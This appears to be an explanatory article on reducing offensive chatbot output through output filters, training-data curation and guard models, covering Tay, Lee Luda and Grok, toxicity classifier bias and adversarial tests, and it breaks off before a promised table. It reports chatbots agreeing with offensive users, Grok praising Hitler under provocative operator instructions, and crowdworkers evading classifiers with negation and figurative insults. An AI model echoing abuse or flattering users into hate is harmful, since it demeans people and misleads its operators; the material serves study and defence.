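# Reducing offensive output in deployed chatbots by output filtering and training-data curation

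## What is offensive output, and why do chatbots produce it?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Chatbots run on phones and websites, and companies also build them into speakers, cars and toys that reply aloud. Nearly all current chatbots use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Sometimes they produce a reply that the company selling the product would never have approved, such as a slur, or a fact unsuitable for the young child who hears it.

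Offensive output is a reply that insults, demeans, threatens or shocks, or that is unsuitable for the person receiving it. Developers have two main ways of reducing it. They can add an output filter, a separate component that checks a reply and can block or replace it before the user receives it. They can also curate the training data by choosing, removing, rewriting or labeling examples before the model learns from them. Another option is to train the model directly on examples of safe answers. Which of these methods helps depends a good deal on where the offensive reply came from.

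### Kinds of offensive output

Hate speech demeans people for belonging to a group, as in "people from that country are all lazy". An insult attacks one person, as in "that was a stupid question". Profanity is swearing, which may attack nobody, as in "damn, that's good news". Sexual content ranges from innuendo to explicit description. Age-inappropriate content is acceptable for adults but not for children, whether or not it is rude. For example, an early version of the chatbot Alana read out part of a news article containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead" (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022, *SAFETYKIT*).

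Automatic tools detect some of these kinds of offensive output better than others. Most classifiers predict toxicity, meaning rude or hateful text likely to drive people out of a conversation, so the Santa Claus line would very probably pass. Lists of bad words miss even more. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) searched for 378 profane words, phrases and patterns in the offensive replies of DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Only 3.35% of those replies contained one, compared with 66.47% of the offensive replies written by human Reddit users. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which seems to have reduced the swearing but left plenty of contempt expressed without it.

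Whether a reply is offensive depends on the listener, as the Santa Claus case shows, and on the preceding turn of the conversation. "I agree completely" is harmless after a complaint about the weather but offensive after a slur. Dinan and colleagues distinguish the "instigator", a chatbot that starts the offence, from the "yea-sayer", which goes along with an offensive user. Their example of a yea-sayer is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which answered "Heck women :(" when a tester told it that women exaggerate their problems at work.

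### From training text to reply

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail how one chatbot, Facebook's BlenderBot, was trained and how it produces replies. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learned to predict text by training on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion. In fine-tuning, it trained further on a smaller, chosen set of conversations that paid crowdworkers had written to display personality, empathy and knowledge. When a user writes something, the model generates a reply piece by piece, keeping ten candidate wordings as it goes. Xu and colleagues then tried adding a safety layer that checks both the user's message and the reply, and substitutes a stock answer if either looks unsafe.

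Current chatbots usually have one more stage between fine-tuning and generation, in which the company running the chatbot writes standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt. These may include a persona, a character for the chatbot to play.

| Stage | What happens | Remedies that act here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text from a huge corpus | Curating the corpus |
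| Fine-tuning | The model learns conversational behaviour from chosen examples | Curating the examples; adding safe replies for the model to learn |
| Operator instructions | The company tells the model how to behave and whom to play | Rewriting the instructions |
| Generation | The model composes the reply | Blocking certain words; shifting the model's internal activations away from toxicity |
| Delivery | The system sends the reply to the screen or speaker | Output filter |

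Xu and colleagues warn that cleaning only the fine-tuning data leaves a model that can still produce offensive language learned in pretraining. Filtering the output does not change the model itself, so anyone who obtains the model can run it without the filter.

### Imitation of the training text

A model that learns to predict human conversation also learns the abuse in it. This is clearest when the model gives a toxic reply to a harmless message, because the toxicity did not come from the user.

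In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often chatbots gave toxic replies to non-toxic messages. They fed two million posts to two chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a larger model fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. Half the posts came from the politics board of 4chan, an internet forum with a reputation for hostility, and half from four Reddit communities. An automatic classifier scored every message and reply for toxicity. With the 4chan posts, toxic replies to non-toxic messages made up 5.21% of all exchanges for BlenderBot and 2.68% for the Twitter model. With the Reddit posts, the range was 0.45% to 1.46%.

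BlenderBot was more likely to give a toxic reply to a toxic 4chan post (about 11% of the time) than to a harmless one (about 7%). But because about 72% of the posts counted as harmless, more of its toxic replies followed harmless posts (5.21% of all exchanges) than toxic ones (3.17%).

"Harmless" here means only that the classifier scored the message below 0.5, which includes loaded questions such as "So again, why do you hate Israel?" (0.463). When Si and colleagues sent three other chatbots polite sentences from crowdworkers, between 0 and 0.71% of exchanges paired a non-toxic message with a toxic reply. But some of the 4chan cases did not involve a loaded question. When asked "What was their conversation about?", BlenderBot replied "it was about how you are a bad person." These models are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant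 gives a toxic reply to a non-toxic message.

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, imitated people much more literally. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and more than 750,000 people used it in less than a month. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion private messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021). Luda answered users by selecting from a store of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written to other people.

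Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that when a user asked about lesbians, Luda answered with words such as "disgusting" and "creepy". Luda also called subway seats for pregnant women disgusting. It worked by matching stored messages to new ones, so the people who wrote the stored messages may have meant such things, or the program may have attached a remark about something else, such as an insect, to the wrong question.

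Scatter Lab said it had filtered discriminatory terms whenever it found them during testing. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded that a keyword filter cannot prevent every inappropriate conversation, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). The company suspended Luda on January 11, 2021, about 20 days after launch. Later that week it said it would discard both the database and the model (The Korea Times, 2021). The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for misusing personal data, not for the hateful replies. Scatter Lab later retrained Luda and brought it back.

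### Agreement with an offensive user

A user's messages can also lead a chatbot to produce offensive output, most crudely when it copies the user's words. Xu and colleagues observed that their models did this frequently. They reasoned that a model trained only on clean text may be vulnerable to this because its training data contains no examples of how to answer abuse.

Agreement is harder to spot, and Baheti and colleagues built the ToxiChat dataset to study it. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, choosing half at random and half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. They added replies to each thread from DialoGPT and from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Five crowdworkers per thread then marked which comments were offensive and whether each one agreed with the comments before it.

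Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments but only 12.89% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment tend to scroll past it, so those who reply are disproportionately those who approve. Whatever the cause, models trained on this text learn the same pattern. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

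The exact figures are uncertain because crowdworkers often disagreed about what counts as agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance). But the direction of the effect looks reliable, since an automated analysis of 5 million further threads found users about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with other comments.

In a follow-up test on 250 offensive threads, human judges found BlenderBot the least offensive of four models, with 13.6% offensive replies against DialoGPT's 26.0%. But BlenderBot also agreed with the offensive comment most often, 26.0% of the time against 21.2% for DialoGPT, often with an opening like "I know right?". A plausible explanation is that BlenderBot was fine-tuned on polite, empathetic conversations, which may have taught it to agree warmly.

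### Learning from users after release

Some developers let a chatbot keep learning from its conversations after release, so users help shape its training data. The standard example is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (IBTimes UK, 2016) quotes Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day of its launch, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

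Microsoft said in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that it had built a lot of filtering into its chatbot Tay and stress-tested the system. It had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for some 40 million people in China, and it expected Tay to improve through contact with more users. Instead, it said, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay."

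Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability, which leaves some doubt about how much Tay learned. A spokesperson told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean little more than getting it to repeat things. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts itself. That sequence is consistent with learning, but copying probably explains part of the episode too.

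Five years later, Scatter Lab wanted to avoid comparisons with Tay. Kim told the public that Luda, unlike Tay, was not immediately trained on its conversations with users. If so, Luda's hateful replies came from messages Scatter Lab had collected beforehand, and preventing live learning would not have stopped them.

### Instructions and personas that invite offence

The last cause is the operator's instructions. A model that is usually inoffensive can produce offensive output when the operator tells it to be provocative or to play a provocative character.

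Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it in a thread. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend that year, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on July 7, a code update changed Grok's behaviour further. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

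xAI investigated by ablation, which means taking parts of the instructions away and watching what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation that the @grok account then posted. It blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, on this account, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever hate speech the thread already contained.

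This is the yea-sayer problem again, except that here the operator had all but instructed the chatbot to agree with users. Musk similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". But compliance cannot explain all of the output, because some of the Nazi references were unprompted, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted.

xAI's attempts at repair reached across several stages of the system. On July 8 it said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, a remedy at delivery, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. By July 12 it had removed the outdated code behind the instructions. Musk, meanwhile, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according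 to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). He was pinning his hopes on the next foundation model, the underlying model that comes out of pretraining.

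## How is offensiveness measured, and whose speech is misjudged?

A developer has to count offensive replies before and after a fix to know whether it worked. Popular chatbots write far too many replies for people to read, so developers do most of the counting with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores each piece of text between 0 and 1. For almost ten years the usual choice was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

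### From annotators' labels to a score

Toxicity scores are based on labels from human annotators, who read a comment, usually without the conversation around it, and mark it as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive someone away. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

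Developers often turn the labels into a fraction. If three annotators out of ten call a comment toxic, its target value y is 0.3. The classifier reads the comment and outputs a number p, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals y. So the classifier's score for an unlabelled comment is in effect a guess at the share of annotators who would have objected to it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. It reads raw bytes instead of whole words, which helps with misspellings and emoji.

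Researchers disagree about whether Jigsaw's toxicity score is a real probability. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, calls the score the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. On that reading, a comment that scores 0.7 is more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more insulting. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike real conversation. On such a collection, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. So the scores are safer for ranking replies than for estimating how many are toxic, and any threshold for blocking needs testing on the product's own conversations.

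Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues. This limit hardly matters for short comments, but a chatbot's answer can be much longer.

Perspective still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Many published results depend on it. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter pretraining data.

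Each of the replacements has a drawback. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own labelled data. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while its name stays the same. Guard models, language models that judge messages against a written policy, give different results when someone rewrites the policy.

### Worst-case scores over repeated samples

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so one reply per message is a poor test. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages and had each model continue every opening 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective scored each continuation. From these scores they computed two measures:

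- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among the 25 continuations of each opening, then average those maxima over all openings.
- Probability of toxicity: the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Here is an invented example with four openings and four continuations each.

| Opening | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
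| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11 | No |
| C | 0.20, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.45 | No |
| D | 0.91, 0.07, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.91 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.45 + 0.91) / 4 = 0.52. The probability of toxicity is 2 / 4 = 0.50. Yet only three of the 16 continuations (19%) score 0.5 or higher, and the average score is 0.24.

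Both measures depend on the worst of many continuations, so they can be high even when few continuations are toxic. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on non-toxic openings and 0.88 on toxic ones. The first figure means that at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more about 48% of the time. This would happen if each continuation had only a 2.6% chance of scoring that high, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. GPT-2's real average was probably higher, since some openings are riskier than others.

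The scores also changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used benchmark. Comparing toxicity figures from papers written in different years is therefore risky, even when the tool has the same name.

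### Why a filter cannot grade itself

Suppose a developer gives the system in the table an output filter that blocks every reply scoring 0.5 or more, then grades the result with the same classifier. The filter removes the three high-scoring replies, so the probability of toxicity falls from 0.50 to zero and the expected maximum falls from 0.52 to about 0.20. The figures would fall by the same amount if the three blocked replies were harmless sentences containing the word "gay" and the reply that scored 0.02 was a veiled racist joke, so the test shows only that the filter is switched on.

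Curating the training data with a classifier creates a milder version of the same problem, because the model learns to avoid whatever the classifier rates as offensive. Grading the output with a different classifier helps, but less so if both classifiers learned from similar labels.

Human ratings show how far to trust automatic scores. When three members of Gehman's team judged 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments people posted on websites, so scoring a chatbot's replies is outside its intended use.

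Offensive replies are rare in a good system, though, and a random sample for human raters may contain almost none. In adversarial tests, people therefore try to provoke unsafe replies, and other people judge the results. Gehman and colleagues found 327 openings that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from every model they tried, including the detoxified ones. Some of these openings were innocuous text that ended in an open quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". The failure rate in an adversarial test measures how well a system withstands provocation, not how often an ordinary user will see something offensive.

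### What lower scores cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared automatic and human judgments of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest cut left 22% of the documents.
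- They filtered the output with a separate classifier, drawing up to four continuations and keeping the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest if none did.
- They used PPLM, a method that shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes.

On non-toxic openings, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.17 with the strictest training filter, 0.05 with the output filter and 0.01 with both. Human raters also saw an improvement, and the methods that scored better with Perspective generally scored better with people. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each of 300 samples per setting.

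After strong detoxification, Perspective still scored some continuations above 0.75, but human raters judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Pushing the score down further at that point may mostly teach a model to stop mentioning gay people. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, about halfway between chance and full agreement.

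Welbl and colleagues then measured how filtering changed the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The strictest training filter raised overall loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the largest rise in loss, although the unfiltered model had predicted it best.

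Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, a dialect common among but not limited to African Americans, than for tweets in "white-aligned" English, which the researchers associated with white users. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as openings, the filtered model's probability of toxicity was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters' average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

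An output filter can block most text about a group while barely raising the loss. If a filter accepts every text at least a fraction ε of the time, the filtered system still assigns each text at least ε times its old probability. Loss per token on a text of n tokens can therefore rise by at most −(ln ε) / n. For example, if a filter lets through only one in a hundred sentences about female actors, the loss on a 50-token sentence rises by at most about 0.09, from a starting value of about 3.4. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that a filter treats groups equally.

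Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods. They measured perplexity, the exponential of loss. One method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a smaller one and raised this ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

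A company would not ship a chatbot at that extreme setting, but crowdworkers noticed the problem at ordinary settings too. They compared continuations of 100 tweet openings, half in each dialect. After openings in African American English, the detoxified models were less fluent and more likely to go off topic. A chatbot may therefore answer a harmless question worse in one dialect than in another. Xu, Pathak and colleagues also mention Microsoft's Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

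### The labels behind the bias

These methods all learned, directly or through a classifier, from text that people had labelled. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) had already found racial bias in such labels. In two widely used collections of tweets, annotators' "offensive" and "abusive" labels correlated with features of African American English (0.42 and 0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% for white-aligned English. These errors were measured against the annotators' own labels, so if those labels were too harsh on the dialect, the true rate of false alarms was higher.

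Perspective had the same weakness. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators could do better by having crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or reminded to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among those told the dialect and 30.1% among those reminded about race. Part of the drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. Still, the drop suggests that much of the bias came from the task's setup, which a developer can change.

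Words for identities cause a related error. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports an audit of Perspective's training data, which found that most comments naming a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the identity words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

### Whether current classifiers still do this

The studies above are from 2019 to 2021, and their models are obsolete. More recent tests show that the errors have changed but not gone away.

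The evidence on dialect bias is thin. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Ghimire is an independent researcher and tested only this model, which is not one of the newest designs. The result shows that biased classifiers are still in use, but not that the latest guard models share the bias.

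There is better evidence on identity terms and on implicit hate, meaning hateful text without slurs or swearing. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a set of mostly implicit statements, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's separate moderation service instead flagged too many harmless statements. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

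In the most recent test, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*) ran five open systems on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, and its multilingual successor, in eleven languages. The harmless sentences deliberately resemble hateful ones, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The hateful sentences contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows some results for the two strongest systems, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard, both guard models from 2025.

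| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 63.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 65.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both models miss more of the hate in Hindi than in any other language tested, and Qwen3Guard misses most of it, even though both have their lowest false-alarm rates in Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each model scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. Qwen3Guard did so 84% of the time in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. The smaller version scored 73%, 55% and 54%, so the extra capability helped in English but did almost nothing in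 Arabic and Hindi, where the model was already weakest.

These percentages overstate how common false alarms are in ordinary conversation, because the harmless sentences were designed to be hard cases. Guard models are also meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The three authors run or advise a company that sells a competing approach, although they have released their code and results. These caveats don't explain the gap between languages, which is the more worrying finding.

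A classifier can also overestimate the toxicity of text in a whole language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara et al., 2025) found that Perspective scored German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, and the result held across translations. Scores for Hindi could instead be too low. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

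### One standard or many

People would still disagree about what is offensive even if classifiers were perfect. Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people. Other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. For people who regularly saw others being targeted, the odds were 0.78 times as high, perhaps because they had grown used to it. Tuning classifiers to each person's ratings improved accuracy by 86% on average. This is the best empirical argument for letting the standard vary by community or household.

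The main argument against letting each user choose the standard is that other people have to live with it too. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A device tuned to such a person would let that language through in front of guests and children. Tuning to someone who has become desensitised has a similar drawback. A common standard is also easier for outsiders to audit than thousands of private ones. A sensible compromise is a minimum standard that no user can lower, with the option of stricter settings.

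Welbl and colleagues argue that language models have no identity, so they should generally not use reclaimed slurs, even though members of the group concerned can use them safely among themselves. But a chatbot should still understand users who speak that way and answer them properly. Developers therefore need to allow more in users' messages than in the chatbot's replies. If they apply one threshold to both, it will be either too strict for users or too lenient for the chatbot.

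Sabadin and colleagues propose a common standard for acts instead of words. For example, the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. To tell these apart, a filter would need information about the sender and the earlier messages, which means analysing more of a family's private conversation. It is unknown whether any system can do this reliably, since Sabadin and colleagues could find no public test set, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams.

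## How do output filters work?

The safety layer that Xu and colleagues added to BlenderBot made it a two-stage system, in which one model writes the replies and a second component screens the conversation. It works in five steps:

1. The user sends a message and the filter scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the system skips to step 4.
2. The language model writes a reply.
3. The filter scores the reply, ideally together with the conversation so far.
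4. The system delivers the reply if it passed. Otherwise it delivers a replacement, such as a stock apology or a change of subject.
5. The system adds whatever it delivered to the conversation history, so that the model can respond sensibly if the user asks about it.

A harmless message can draw an offensive reply, as BlenderBot's answers to some 4chan posts showed, so checking only the user's message is not enough. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) notes that a long answer can also start well and turn harmful several paragraphs in. It reports that most commercial systems now use one guard model for messages and another for replies.

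A strict check on messages can also block reasonable questions, such as when a child has to use a rude word to ask what it means. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public test sets differ more in how they classify messages than in how they classify replies. Some label borderline messages as acceptable, on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them as messages to block.

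### Word lists

The simplest filter compares each reply with a list of banned words. A variant called blocking works while the model is still writing. In BlenderBot, it removes any of the ten candidate wordings that would complete a listed word or phrase. The model continues with the remaining candidates, so no blocked reply needs replacing.

Xu and colleagues tested word blocking on 2,000 Reddit conversations. Without blocking, 1.7% of BlenderBot's replies contained a listed word, and a trained classifier flagged 10.0% as offensive. Blocking removed all the listed words, but the classifier still flagged 9.1% of replies with one list and 7.9% with another. Most of the flagged replies had contained no listed words, so even if the first list had made every reply with a listed word harmless, the flagged share would have fallen only to 8.3%.

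Word lists are still useful as a backstop. They use almost no compute, and they can guarantee that a chatbot never outputs a particular word, which no trained classifier can do.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

A trained classifier scores the whole sentence, so it can in principle tell an insult from a harmless use of the same word. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with BERT, a Google language model, and fine-tuned it on labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. On new comments from the same source, its precision (the share of flagged comments that were offensive) was 85.3%. Its recall (the share of offensive comments that it flagged) was 81.5%. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score:

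F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 83.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, which looked good for 2019. But it did very badly against people trying to fool it. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass. Each worker could score up to five points, with two attempts at each, and the average was 4.56.

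The researchers then retrained the classifier on 1,000 of the offensive messages it had missed, and repeated the exercise twice. The workers' average score fell to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no classifier to evade, compared with 2.6% of the messages in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The adversarial messages relied more on figurative language, knowledge of the world and negation. By the third round, "not" appeared in 9.8% of them, compared with 2.8% of the messages written without a classifier.

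The hardened classifier caught more of such messages but also raised more false alarms. On the original Wikipedia comments, its recall rose to 86.1% while its precision fell to 71.4%.

The classifier also still checked messages one at a time. When Dinan and colleagues let workers continue an existing conversation, the average score rose back to 2.89. In one example, a speaker says they love to read, and the worker replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply contains no offensive words and is a jibe only because of the previous message. Giving the classifier the earlier turns raised its F1 on these conversations from 56.8 to 60.5, or from 59.0 to 66.4 in a version that marked which part of the text was the new message. A much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of individual words, scored lower with the earlier turns (23.6) than without them (37.1), probably because it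 is too crude to use them.

### Learning from conversations with chatbots

Chatbots make different mistakes than people do, so for *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and tried to goad them into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

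The instructions to workers made a large difference. Many workers began with profanity, which existing classifiers already caught. When Xu and colleagues suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages but drew more unsafe replies from the chatbot. Workers also drew unsafe replies more often later in each conversation, probably because they had learned that chatbot's weak points. A safety test of only two or three turns will therefore tend to overestimate a chatbot's safety.

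On held-out conversations from the new set, three classifiers trained on older data scored between 60.7 and 61.5 F1. Adding the new conversations to the training data raised the score to 80.8. A version given only the latest message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples and only a little from context.

Training and test conversations came from the same exercise, which favours the new classifier. However, its higher score did not come from changing the subject more often. When people chatted normally, a system with the 2019 conversation classifier changed the subject in 4.9% of its replies, compared with 0.3% for a system with the new classifier. One of the three classifiers trained on older data did equally well on this measure.

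### Guard models and written policies

These classifiers learn a policy only from labelled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new labels and retrain them. A guard model can instead take the rules as text.

Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example. According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), the first version was a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and the third covers eight languages. It receives a list of hazard categories along with the conversation, then classifies the latest message as safe or unsafe. It is also trained on its own list of categories, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that Llama Guard 4 applies its built-in categories unless the developer overrides them. Google built a similar model, ShieldGemma, on its Gemma family of open models.

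OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to work from whatever policy the developer supplies. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. A toy company could add a rule about Santa Claus to its policy and apply it the same day.

It is not clear how closely such models follow a policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once and had to give the correct label under every policy. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would get all of seven policies right only 48% of the time. But OpenAI says that a classifier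 trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so using a written policy is convenient but may not give the highest accuracy.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller guard model that treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about a supplied policy. This is flexible but can require more model calls. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* called Shieldstral ten times for every post to apply a policy with ten kinds of harm.

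Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for text that some reasonable policies would treat as safe and others as unsafe. To find such text, the team trained strict and lenient versions of a classifier and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Developers choose either a strict mode, which blocks controversial text, or a loose mode, which allows it.

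### How accurate the guards are

The table gives F1 scores for several guards. Lenin and colleagues compiled the first two columns, mostly from other developers' reports. The last column is from the Qwen Team and covers RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of text that includes insults, slurs and attacks on identity groups.

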